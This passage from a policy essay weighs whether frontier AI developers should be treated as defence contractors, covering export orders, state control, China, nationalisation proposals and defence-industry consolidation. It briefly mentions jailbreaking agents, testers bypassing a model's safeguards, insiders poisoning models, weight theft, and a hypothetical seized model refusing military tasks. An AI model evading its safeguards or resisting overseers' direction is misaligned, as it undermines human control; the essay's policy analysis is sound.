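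A commercial licence for Claude does not give the Pentagon that ability. The Pentagon could get more by paying for a military version, but the rights in a model are hard to split according to who funded each part. An aircraft maker can keep the rights in a privately funded engine and share those in a publicly funded radar. Further training usually changes numbers throughout a model, so the work the Pentagon paid for would be mixed with Anthropic's. They could avoid this by storing the changes in a separate file, which some training methods allow.

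Ordinary Pentagon contracts also require a company to keep working during a dispute, which commercial contracts seldom do. Trope gives the example of Google's work on Project Maven, a system for identifying objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the work. Google refused, but later chose not to seek another Maven contract. Stopping halfway could have breached the contract and damaged the performance record that officials consult when they choose suppliers. The prototype agreements of July 2025 do not have to require work to continue during a dispute, so an AI company may have more freedom to stop.

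### Arms-export licences

The State Department licenses exports of weapons, and of software and technical information made specifically for them. General-purpose AI models normally come under the Commerce Department's looser rules. If a company trained a model specifically to guide missiles, the State Department's rules would probably apply. Showing the technical details to a foreign colleague, even in California, would then count as an export and need a licence.

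The Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic gives an idea of how such a rule would affect a company that sells to the public. The order required a licence for any transfer of the Fable or Mythos models to a foreign person, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* reported that Anthropic shut the models down for everyone because it could not separate its users by nationality in real time.

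The order's legal basis was weak in at least one respect. An essay in the Harvard Law Review points out that the department cited a rule on military-intelligence users from certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied the order to foreigners from every country. The essay adds that the export rules do not treat lawful residents as foreign. A French researcher with a green card could therefore have kept working on Mythos while the order was in force, but cannot get a Top Secret clearance.

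### Six degrees of state control

When a company works for the military, the state can control anywhere from almost none of its business to nearly all of it. The table runs from the least control to the most.

| Relationship | What the state controls | Historical example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vendor | Its own purchases | IBM, which supplied punched-card machines for Social Security records in the 1930s |
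| Cleared contractor | Security and staffing of the classified work | Kodak, which sold film to families and also made it for spy satellites |
| Dedicated prime contractor | Most of the company's orders, and so much of what it develops | Newport News Shipbuilding, the only American builder of large aircraft carriers |
| Government-funded research centre | The research programme and most of the budget | MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, founded in 1951 to work on air defence |
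| Government-owned plant run by a company | The plant and everything it makes | Hanford, where DuPont produced plutonium in the 1940s |
| Nationalised company | The whole business | Rolls-Royce, which the British government took over in 1971 and sold in 1987 |

The US Army directed the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and owned its main plants, but relied heavily on private companies to run them. DuPont built and ran the Hanford plant, while Union Carbide and a Kodak subsidiary ran uranium plants in Tennessee. The University of California managed the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists designed the bombs.

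DuPont took the job for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Critics had accused it of profiteering in the First World War, and it did not want to become a permanent nuclear weapons maker. The government in turn protected it from liability. Because the government owned the plant, it could bring in General Electric as the new operator when DuPont left in 1946.

Copying this arrangement for AI would be much harder, because the companies already own the models and lease or own the data centres. The government was the Manhattan Project's only customer and paid about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The remaining money is more than three times what the Manhattan Project cost. Anthropic has also committed to spending about $800 billion on compute. A government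 that wanted to own the equivalent of Hanford would have to buy out these investments or build its own data centres, and it would still need the companies' researchers.

### Where the American companies stand

Anthropic is mainly an ordinary vendor, and even by the highest estimate, Pentagon sales were a small part of its revenue. It also became a cleared contractor when it received its Top Secret clearance. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Claude Gov gives each request a risk score that Anthropic cannot see.

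The blacklisting has since made Anthropic less like a defence contractor. Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off the company's models. The government can also end a company's clearance once it no longer needs access to classified information. But the separation is incomplete, because the Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* says that Anthropic has placed engineers at the National Security Agency to help with cyber operations against China.

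OpenAI is also a cleared contractor in practice, since it supplies classified networks and has agreed to place engineers with military commands. Google does classified work too, alongside its vast advertising and cloud business. SpaceX is the closest to a dedicated prime contractor, because it launches many of the Pentagon's satellites. Its AI business, formerly xAI, sells mostly to the public, so SpaceX as a whole fits that description better than its AI business does. None of these companies is a government research centre, runs a state-owned AI plant or belongs to the state.

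The scale measures ownership and contracts, so it misses control through regulation. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, without owning a share or signing a contract, briefly decided who could use Anthropic's commercial models. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first, according to DW. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that it could face similar orders.

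The Cairo Review calls this "soft nationalization" and expects officials to seek more control over releases while leaving the companies in private hands. Its best evidence is a presidential order of June 2026, which set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government 30 days' access to a model before release. The order rejected compulsory licensing, so "nationalization" is a strong word for it. But some AI executives reportedly think the government now expects early access, and a company that depends on official goodwill may not feel free to refuse.

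### How China compares

China's policy of military-civil fusion aims to share technology in both directions between the armed forces and civilian companies. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015, and the new Five-Year Plan continues it. The public evidence does not support the inference, common among American politicians, that every Chinese AI company therefore works for the army. According to The Cairo Review, there is no evidence that Chinese AI developers have been deeply involved in the country's military industry, whereas American ones openly supply the Pentagon and intelligence agencies.

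Chinese secrecy could hide such work, and an American official has accused DeepSeek of supporting the Chinese military but published no proof. The military doesn't need a contract to use DeepSeek's models, because anyone can download the weights. In 2025 the state arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that used a DeepSeek model, but Norinco could have built it without DeepSeek's help.

The Communist Party's presence inside companies is better documented. Chinese law requires companies to allow party organisations to operate, and the party's own rules call for one wherever at least three party members work. In some companies these organisations mainly run meetings and training sessions. Outsiders have little evidence on whether they influence decisions about training or releasing AI models.

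The state also holds what are often called golden shares in some internet companies, usually stakes of about 1% that carry unusual rights. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. This gives officials a direct say in the business for very little money. By contrast, the state funds' larger investments in Zhipu and Moonshot do not by themselves prove that the state has a veto.

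The evidence for travel limits on researchers is weaker. In 2025 American news organisations, citing unnamed sources, reported that Chinese officials had advised leading AI researchers not to visit the United States and that some DeepSeek employees had given up their passports. China has long restricted travel by officials and some employees of state companies, so the reports are plausible. But the government has published no general travel ban for AI researchers, and nobody outside China knows how many people any restrictions cover.

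Chinese officials can direct a company without buying it, through licences, state customers and access to computing power. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering" and argues that it makes formal nationalisation less necessary. Beijing also has a reason to avoid a takeover, which could drive away the researchers who make a company valuable. Washington would face the same risk if it classified a frontier model and shut out the non-citizens who helped to build it.

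## Arguments for and against treating AI companies as defence contractors

People who want to treat AI companies as defence contractors usually want the models to have military-grade protection and the government to have the final say over how they are used. A company can accept the protection without giving the government that control. Kodak, for example, guarded its work on spy satellites and still sold film to the public. Several of the arguments for contractor status support only the protection.

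### Models worth stealing

*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) makes the most detailed case for protection. Arnold, a political scientist, compares frontier companies to private nuclear facilities and thinks rules on disclosing safety tests cannot protect them from foreign spies. Much of the evidence comes from an April 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which describes attacks that could paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000, and one that lets hackers work out a small model's design from the electricity its hardware uses.

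Arnold proposes three tiers of rules. Low-risk models would face almost none. Developers of intermediate models would have to test them for safety and keep the weights and new algorithms secret. For high-risk models, the government would audit the data centres, vet staff for security clearance, and treat both the model and the methods for building it as state secrets. A model's tier would depend on traits such as how well it plans, how far it acts on its own, and whether it resists attempts to change its goals.

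Model weights deserve strong protection because nobody can undo a theft, and a thief can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. But the strategic gain from stealing them fades quickly. A Chinese developer that stole the best American model on its release day would gain about seven months, the average lag of Chinese models behind American ones, and would still need chips to run it. Stolen training methods would be worth more because the thief could use them to build the next model too.

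Guards and clearances do not prevent distillation, and they only partly protect against insiders. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has warned that a rogue developer could "poison the model", Fortune (2026) reported. Vetting makes that less likely, but Edward Snowden held a Top Secret clearance and worked for a defence contractor when he copied National Security Agency files in 2013.

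Ordinary clearance rules would also shut out most non-citizens. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, warns that such controls would make it very hard for American companies to hire the foreign researchers they depend on. A security regime for AI would therefore need a way to vet foreigners rather than exclude them.

### If a model is a weapon

Soon after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, the economics blogger Noah Smith argued in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* that governments should treat AI itself as a weapon.

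The first argument is that a state cannot enforce its laws if a private group can defeat it by force, which is why Americans may own guns but not working tanks or nuclear bombs. AI executives themselves predict that models will become as powerful as nuclear weapons. Smith argues that if they are right, no government will let a company keep full control of such a model. Smith quotes the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who says Anthropic must either accept a subordinate position or expect the government to destroy the company or remove its chief executive.

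The second argument is that customers could use AI agents to kill many people. Agents can carry out longer and longer tasks, so an angry teenager who tricks one into ignoring its restrictions might soon be able to order a dangerous virus. Smith admits that society tolerates cars, which can also kill crowds, because the economy needs them. But he suspects that agents remain unregulated mainly because nobody has yet used one for a massacre.

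Treating AI companies as defence contractors would not stop a teenager from misusing a public model, since the teenager could still buy a subscription from one of those contractors. Preventing this would require safeguards in the public models and checks on customers. Cars are a useful precedent, because governments license drivers and set safety standards for manufacturers without putting the industry under military control.

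The argument about companies depends on AI models having power that rivals the US military's, and Thompson concedes that current models do not. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, adds in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?* that predicting how a government will behave does not justify that behaviour. Wiblin also doubts that fear of private power explained the blacklisting, because a government with that fear would have regulated the whole industry instead of punishing one company. This second point has weakened since March, because the administration also restricted the release of OpenAI's newest model in June.

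The comparison with weapons can be tested on who pays for development, who else buys, and whether anyone can inspect or copy the product.

| | Fighter aircraft | Enriched uranium | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for development | Mostly governments | Governments built the industry; power companies now buy most of the fuel | Investors and commercial customers |
| Who else buys | Allied governments, with US approval | Power companies, at low enrichment | Companies and individuals worldwide |
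| Can an inspector check it? | Yes, against a written specification | Yes, instruments measure its quantity and enrichment | Only partly, because tests sample its behaviour |
| Can someone copy it? | Only with factories and years of work | No, each kilogram needs more uranium and more enrichment | Yes, within minutes |

The contractor model suits fighter aircraft because the government pays for them and decides who else may buy them. Lockheed Martin earns 92.5% of its revenue from government contracts, according to Dubach's *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*. The F-35 alone brings in 26% of the company's $71 billion in annual sales. Anthropic earns only a tiny share of its revenue from the Pentagon, so government spending buys less influence over Anthropic than over Lockheed.

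Uranium is a closer match, because the same material can be used for electricity or weapons. Governments can draw a legal line between the two uses by measuring enrichment. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, most power reactors need 3% to 5%, and weapons need about 90%. AI has no comparable measure of capability. The amount of computing used in training is easy to count, but it isn't a reliable guide, since DeepSeek's R1 matched Grok 3 with a small fraction of it.

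AI is even harder to inspect when the customer only rents it. According to *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026), the US military has limited ability to oversee the models and data behind its decisions because it mostly rents its AI.

AI models differ from physical defence goods most in how easily they can be copied. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in about 13 minutes. A thief could then make a thousand copies of it, which is impossible with stolen uranium. This strengthens the case for guarding the weights, but not the case for letting officials choose an AI company's customers.

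### Who decides what the military may do

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's CTO, told reporters in February 2026 that Congress passes laws, agencies write the detailed rules, and the Pentagon follows them. He argued that a company that adds its own restrictions is making policy, and "that is not democratic" (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use*, 2026). Michael also wanted safeguards, but ones designed for military work, and gave the example of a drone swarm that attacks a base faster than people can react.

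The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, supported the government in court. O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, argues that a company cannot market itself as indispensable to American power and then decide when the country may use its technology to defend itself. O'Neill's colleague Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but says it cannot become part of military systems while keeping a "private veto" over lawful operations.

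Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, makes the best version of the argument that suppliers should not set terms on how the military uses their products. Even a term as innocent as a ban on targeting civilians requires someone to decide who counts as a civilian and what counts as targeting. A supplier with a say in those decisions would influence how the country fights.

Wiblin grants that this may be a good reason for the Pentagon to find another supplier, but argues that democracy requires only that elected leaders make decisions about national security, not that a company supply its work for any purpose the government chooses, on the government's terms. Wiblin also cites a YouGov poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support companies' limits on military use as to want the military to use the tools however it likes. Public support for such limits does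 not settle who has the authority to set them.

Thayer and Wiblin therefore agree that a company may refuse to sell and that the Pentagon may refuse to buy. They disagree about a supplier that wants to keep both its contract and its conditions. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy for the Trump administration, thinks the military probably should not accept such conditions. But two administrations had accepted Anthropic's, and Ball argued that the rational response was to cancel the contract and explain why. The August court ruling also left the Pentagon free to do that.

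A company's conditions on government use are easier to defend when they concern what its product can reliably do. An aircraft maker that tells the air force how much weight a wing can bear is not seen as exercising a veto. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons was partly about reliability, because the company said Claude was not reliable enough to run them. Such a limit should loosen as models improve. Michael's objection has more force against the limit on mass surveillance, which was a judgement about what the state ought to do. But Wiblin points out that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome that kind of limit as a check on a less scrupulous successor.

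The administration has since made its view general policy. On 5 June 2026, a national security directive required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit the government's use of their technology, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A supplier can still refuse a use it thinks unsafe, but it will probably lose the government as a customer.

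A company's refusal works as a veto only when the military has no other good option. According to Toh and Mullins, it was still unclear in October 2026 whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Claude. They want the government to rebuild its own ability to develop and oversee military AI, starting with the data systems. Taxpayers paid to develop the Maven Smart System, which the military uses to choose targets, but Palantir owns it and licenses it back to the government. Public capacity would cost more at first, as Toh and Mullins admit, but it would give elected officials more control than forcing an unwilling company to cooperate.

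### One product for soldiers and civilians

Most of a frontier model's customers are civilians. According to Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), a developer recovers much of the training cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up and prices fall. Companies are also building data centres for a worldwide market, and nobody would spend $100 billion on one to serve only the hundred or so companies that the government approves.

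If a developer can charge top prices for six months after it finishes a model, waiting 30 days for a government review uses up a sixth of that time, and waiting 90 days uses up half. Chatham House notes that the administration reportedly considered 90 days for its voluntary scheme before it settled on 30. The real loss could be smaller, because officials can test a model while the company is still doing its own tests.

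Supporters of closer ties reply that companies have long served both military and civilian customers. Boeing built the B-47 and B-52 bombers with the military, then used the technology in the 707 airliner. But Boeing could sell an airline a 707 without selling it a bomber, whereas military and civilian uses of AI are harder to separate. Even if an AI company trains a separate version for the military, a model that can find flaws in an enemy's software can also find them in a customer's own code. When the government worried about the hacking skills of Anthropic's models in June, civilian customers lost access as well.

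Commercial demand also influences what AI companies build. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) predicts that it will affect how controllable and reliable AI systems become, which matters for national security. Hospitals and banks, like armies, want models that follow instructions and keep secrets. If the Pentagon replaced commercial customers as the companies' main source of income, it would have to pay for improvements that it now gets almost free.

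### Know-how that can walk out

In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who spent several years on the technical side of a frontier company, mainly argues that a government can seize a data centre but cannot make researchers work hard. Much of the knowledge that makes such a company successful is unwritten, such as which experiments to trust and which settings to try next. The people who know these things are often already rich, and California law lets them join a competitor at any time.

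The essay describes a hypothetical conflict in which the government forces Anthropic to hand over a model. Within three months, that model falls behind the best. The government then gets the newest version, but the model refuses some military tasks, so the government orders the company to retrain it. The retraining takes twice as long as normal, and three or four important researchers leave within a month. Investors become nervous, and the government has to rescue the company in return for seats on the board, so it ends up controlling a company that is no longer a leader.

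The scenario is plausible, but it is a thought experiment about a company that resists. OpenAI and Google accepted the Pentagon's terms and are still among the leading AI companies. When Google left Project Maven after its employees protested, the military continued the project with Palantir, and Google has since returned to classified work. So the argument counts heavily against compulsion but only slightly against contracts a company signs willingly.

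Recruitment also counts against a new government laboratory. Meta offered researchers from its rivals pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars but, when jhallard wrote in 2026, had still not rejoined the leading companies. A civil-service salary would attract fewer people, although some would come for the mission.

The staff may not keep this power. AI companies are trying to automate their own research, and jhallard expects control to move from researchers to executives as they succeed. Fifteen executives in charge of automated research would be much easier to coerce than two hundred irreplaceable researchers, because the government can threaten the executives with regulation, lawsuits or dismissal. If the government waited, it might therefore get the control it wants without driving away the talent.

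### Secrecy and safety research

Outside researchers find dangers that a developer has missed or would rather not publicise. If the government classified frontier models, most of these researchers would lose access. The June order was a brief example. Chatham House notes that restrictions on foreigners also exclude the safety institutes of allied countries, which weakens the shared evidence that governments would need in a crisis. Rozenshtein adds that a ban on foreign employees could keep out some of the people needed to fix the problem that had worried the government.

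Some safety work is already moving out of public view. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures in August 2026, while lawmakers criticised its approach as ad hoc. There can be good reasons for secrecy, since a detailed account of how someone got around a model's safeguards would also show the next attacker how to do it.

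The state could keep weights and training methods secret while letting companies publish test results and safety techniques. The boundary would be hard to draw, since a safety technique may reveal how the company trained the model. Scientists could also study open-weight models, but these may not show the dangers of the strongest systems.

Arnold has written widely about the harm of excessive government secrecy, but still wants the most dangerous models treated as state secrets. The proposal would be stronger if it gave outside safety researchers a way to get clearance. Otherwise, the government could protect a model from theft but learn too late that the model was unsafe.

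### The state steps in anyway

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that the US government would take charge of the most advanced AI by 2027 or 2028. He expected an arrangement like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin rather than formal nationalisation. His main claim was a prediction, but he also argued that the state should prepare for its role, because spies would already have taken the secrets if it stepped in late.

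Aschenbrenner gives three further reasons for a government role. Only the state has an established chain of command for weapons this powerful, whereas the special governance arrangements of AI companies failed when first tested. Only intelligence agencies can protect models from other intelligence agencies. And a single project could use some of its lead to pause for safety tests, while a company that paused alone would lose to its competitors.

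| Forecast in 2024 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI brings in more than $100 billion a year for big technology companies by about 2026 | Anthropic alone earned at a rate of $68 billion a year in the third quarter |
| Officials seriously consider a Manhattan Project for AI in about 2026–27 | A congressional commission had already recommended one; the administration chose voluntary testing |
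| Leading companies merge, more or less voluntarily | They remain separate competitors |
| Congress provides trillions of dollars for chips and power | Private investors pay for most of the construction |
| The main researchers move to a secure site by 2027–28 | No company has announced such a move |

Aschenbrenner was right that the government would not leave frontier AI alone. In June, the administration imposed controls on Anthropic ten days after disclaiming compulsory licensing. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) described the result as a licensing regime in practice. S&P Global reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of export controls, told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary scheme.

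The form was different, though, because the government has acted more through orders and informal requests than through contracts, and it took its most forceful measures against a company it had already expelled as a supplier. The forecast's later stages may still come true, since most of them run to 2028.

The June episode also raises doubts about how well officials would run such a project. They said testers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and shown a dangerous hacking ability. Anthropic replied that the testers had found a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The government lifted its order after 18 days. Aschenbrenner expects a government project to make decisions like this every week, on worse information. He admits that such a project might not be competent, but considers private companies the bigger gamble.

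Even if state involvement is inevitable, that is only a reason to plan for it. The plan could be a licensing law, security rules or a public research centre, none of which requires AI companies to become defence contractors.

### A Manhattan Project and the rival's reply

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence. MeriTalk reported that it was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations that year. Commissioners justified the idea by saying that China was racing towards the same goal, but their 793-page report contained no evidence of such a programme in China.

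American politicians have exaggerated a rival's progress before. In the late 1950s they warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. New intelligence later showed that the Soviets had four, while the United States had dozens. By then, the supposed gap had helped justify a large American build-up.

An openly military programme could also cause the race it is meant to win. Suppose American companies would reach some milestone in 36 months and Chinese companies in 43, a gap of seven months. If a national programme makes the Americans 20% faster, they need only 30 months, and the gap grows to 13 months if China does not react. But if China responds with a programme that makes its own developers 20% faster, they need about 36 months and the gap shrinks to just under six. In this example, any Chinese speed-up of more than about 16% leaves the United States with a smaller lead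 than it would have had without the programme. Both countries also reach the milestone sooner, which leaves less time for safety work.

Secrecy might not prevent this reaction. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. Observers in Beijing would likewise notice if well-known AI researchers disappeared from public view to work at a guarded site.

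Nobody outside the Chinese leadership can say how China would respond if the United States treated its AI companies as defence contractors. China may militarise its AI industry whatever Washington does. But it has not openly committed itself to a race for general AI, and as far as is publicly known, its leading developers do little military work. A highly publicised American project would give China a reason to commit to that race and to involve those developers in more military work. Tighter security at American data centres would provoke China much less.

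### Taking the companies over

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues from the left that the state should own AI companies outright, using the Defense Production Act to seize them without compensating their owners. Ackerman calls ownership a "sovereignty question" because a few rich owners control a potential weapon of mass destruction and decide how much risk everyone else must bear. One example is a bill Anthropic supports, which, on Ackerman's reading, would let regulators block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause at least $1 billion of damage.

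The law does not support this plan. The Act no longer lets the president requisition property, and the US Constitution requires fair payment for private property the government takes. At their valuations in the first half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic would together have cost about $1.8 trillion, nearly twice the Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2026. Ackerman also objects that the companies are becoming part of the "Security State". Nationalisation would give that state direct control of their models, unless Congress placed them under a civilian body.

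Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, propose that if investors abandon OpenAI and Anthropic, the government should turn their research teams into national laboratories under congressional oversight and run their computing like a water or electricity utility. They cite public AI laboratories in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore as precedents. Their plan depends on a financial collapse, which they expected because models lose their value within months and free competitors are close behind. Anthropic's revenue has kept growing quickly since then, and the collapse had not happened by early December.

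Free-market critics reject every version of the defence-contractor model. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that each major technological revolution has led to calls for central management or public ownership. That history is a good reason for scepticism, but it includes nuclear technology, where governments kept control of the weapons and few people now think they should have privatised them.

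### Guarding models without choosing their uses

American nuclear power plants show how strict security can coexist with private business. Private companies own most of them, and the government does not decide who buys their electricity, but federal rules require armed guards, background checks on staff who enter sensitive areas, and defences against a specified level of attack.

Congress could put similar duties on any company whose models pass a danger threshold, whether or not it sells to the Pentagon. The risks of theft, sabotage by insiders and unlimited copying support such a law. Aschenbrenner's point about acting early also supports it, because a secure data centre takes years to build. Arnold suggests the government should share the cost, which is reasonable if the whole country benefits.

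Most of these arguments do not justify letting officials decide what the models do for customers or forcing a company to serve the military. The democratic argument supports letting the Pentagon choose suppliers that accept its terms, and Smith's worry about dangerous customers supports checks on the public's access. Only Smith's argument about a private power that could defeat the state would justify full control of use, and it would apply only to a model with that ability.

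Power over security can easily become power over use, as the June order showed. Rozenshtein therefore wants Congress to write a framework with clear standards and a defined process. Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a law that would let the government block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism. Such a law would give the state more formal power over AI companies than most defence contracts do, but officials would have to show what danger they had found before using that power.

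## What closer ties do to competition

Large companies can afford to meet strict security rules more easily than small ones can. Government work can also reduce competition when big awards go to existing suppliers, when changing supplier is slow and expensive, and when officials protect a company they rely on from competition law or bankruptcy. All of this has happened in the American defence industry. The main difference in AI is that developers earn nearly all their money from customers other than the government.

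### How government work favours large suppliers

Suppose clearances, audits and separate servers cost a company $4 million a year. That is 2% of a contract worth $200 million a year, but 40% of one worth $10 million a year. Delays also hurt small companies more than large ones. A personal clearance takes 243 days on average, according to Dubach, and the Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a facility clearance. A start-up with enough cash for two years could use up most of that cash while waiting. A Pentagon official quoted in the U.S. Air Force's *DOD Report* said the number of small businesses among the Pentagon's prime contractors had declined.

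Large awards give rivals fewer chances to bid. In July 2025 the US Army combined 75 software contracts into one agreement with the data company Palantir, worth up to $10 billion. Combining contracts can save money, but competitors that might have won some of the 75 now can't bid for that work until the agreement ends.

The Pentagon's larger contracts are less likely to be competitive. About 90% of its contract awards and orders are competitive, but they account for only 50% to 60% of the money, according to the Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022). If nine contracts worth $1 million each attract several bidders and one worth $9 million attracts a single bidder, 90% of the contracts are competitive but only half the money is. For major weapons and equipment, 15% to 40% of the money is usually awarded competitively.

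Vendor lock-in can begin with a small part of a system. Suppose the Pentagon pays $900 million to develop a radar, and the contractor adds a processor it developed with $30 million of its own money. The Pentagon can show other companies the design of everything except the processor, and without that they may be unable to upgrade the radar. Procurement officials call this "Swiss cheese" data rights.

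Officials have sometimes tried to protect the suppliers they need. In 1971 Congress agreed to guarantee up to $250 million in loans to Lockheed, which had nearly gone bankrupt developing an airliner. In 1981 the Pentagon urged the Justice Department to drop its competition case against the telephone company AT&T, because the military relied on AT&T's network. The department refused, and AT&T agreed to be broken up the next year.

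Important suppliers cannot count on such help. Lockheed Martin abandoned its purchase of the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne in February 2022 after the Federal Trade Commission sued to block it, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Promoting Defense Industry Competition for National Security’s—Not Competition’s—Sake*. No leading American AI developer is known to have received such protection, though a government that owned shares in one would have a financial reason to offer it.

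### The Last Supper

In 1993 the defence secretary, Les Aspin, and his deputy, William Perry, invited 20 to 25 heads of defence companies to a dinner. Norm Augustine, who ran the defence company Martin Marietta, named it the Last Supper. Perry showed the guests a graph with more companies on it than the shrinking post-Cold War budget could support. He predicted that some would go out of business and encouraged the companies to merge. The Pentagon would not choose the mergers, but it would reimburse some of the costs of reorganising afterwards. The mergers led to job losses, so the policy became known as "payoffs for layoffs" (Mullins, 2025, *The Myths of the Last Supper*).

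The number of aerospace and defence prime contractors fell from 51 to five: Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Boeing. The Pentagon's 2022 report also counts the American suppliers of particular weapons:

| Product | 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
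| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Mullins, a former Pentagon adviser, argues that the industry would have consolidated without the dinner. During the military build-up of the early 1980s, many manufacturers were losing civilian sales to foreign competitors and came to rely on the Pentagon. Government statisticians studied 537 industries and found that the number selling at least a tenth of their output to the military, directly or indirectly, rose from 21 in 1977 to 45 in 1985. When the defence budget fell, many companies had little other business. Mullins accepts that the Pentagon may have sped up the mergers and prevented some scrutiny by competition authorities.

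Later mergers support this explanation. According to a 2018 study that the Department of Defense cites, defence companies made deals worth $10 billion to $11 billion a year when military spending was falling, compared with $4.5 billion a year during the nine years of growth after the September 2001 attacks. Pentagon spending on AI is rising, so the pressure that drove the mergers of the 1990s is absent for now. It could appear if commercial demand for AI collapsed and developers needed government contracts to stay in business.

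### What the mergers did to contracts and costs

Carril and Duggan (2020), in *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement*, measured the effects of the four largest defence mergers of the 1990s. They compared markets that the mergers affected more with markets they affected less, because changes in defence budgets and procurement rules at the same time would have distorted a simple before-and-after comparison. If two companies both make missiles but only one makes engines, their merger removes a competitor for missiles but not for engines.

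The researchers divided Pentagon purchases from 1985 to 2001 into 97 product markets. For each market, they used the companies' earlier market shares to predict how much the mergers would increase concentration. They checked whether contracts changed more in markets where the predicted increase was larger. To test the method, they repeated the analysis for a merger between Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman that regulators had blocked, and found no similar effect.

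Concentration reduced competition for contracts. If two companies that each held 10% of a market had merged, the share of money that the Pentagon awarded without competition or after a single bid would have risen by seven percentage points. The share awarded through cost-plus contracts would have risen by five points.

Carril and Duggan found no evidence that the mergers raised costs, although federal authorities regard non-competitive and cost-plus contracts as prone to waste. Spending fell in the more affected markets relative to the others, and officials modified fewer contracts after signing them. The economists also followed 194 large weapons programmes and compared the 118 run by merging companies with the rest. After a merger, a programme's total cost was 1% to 2% higher than expected, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

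That result doesn't prove that the mergers were harmless. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 9% to a rise of about 13%, and a 13% rise would add $1.3 billion to a $10 billion programme. The mergers may also have let the companies that stayed independent charge more, in which case comparing them with the merged companies would hide the effect. And the economists could not measure quality, so they would have missed any harm from a contractor that kept its price steady but cut back on testing.

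The preferred explanation is that the government was such an important customer that companies did not dare to overcharge it. A missile maker that raises its price risks losing the next contract, and it has few other customers.

The Pentagon lacks this power over frontier AI companies. Its 2025 award to Anthropic was worth at most 0.15% of the company's recent sales, so the threat of losing it would not restrain Anthropic's prices. If the leading AI developers merged, the Pentagon would depend on commercial customers to resist price increases. That protection is strong for products that banks and hospitals also buy, but weak for a version made only for the military.

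### Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to identify objects in drone footage, because it had far more video than its analysts could watch. Palantir stepped in soon after Google withdrew in 2018 and has been the main supplier since, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*.

The project's best-known product, the Maven Smart System, combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other information on one map. A user can select a possible target, compare the weapons available nearby and order a strike. In military exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using the system did as well as a targeting team of more than 2,000 had in the Iraq War. In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran in 2026, American forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets.

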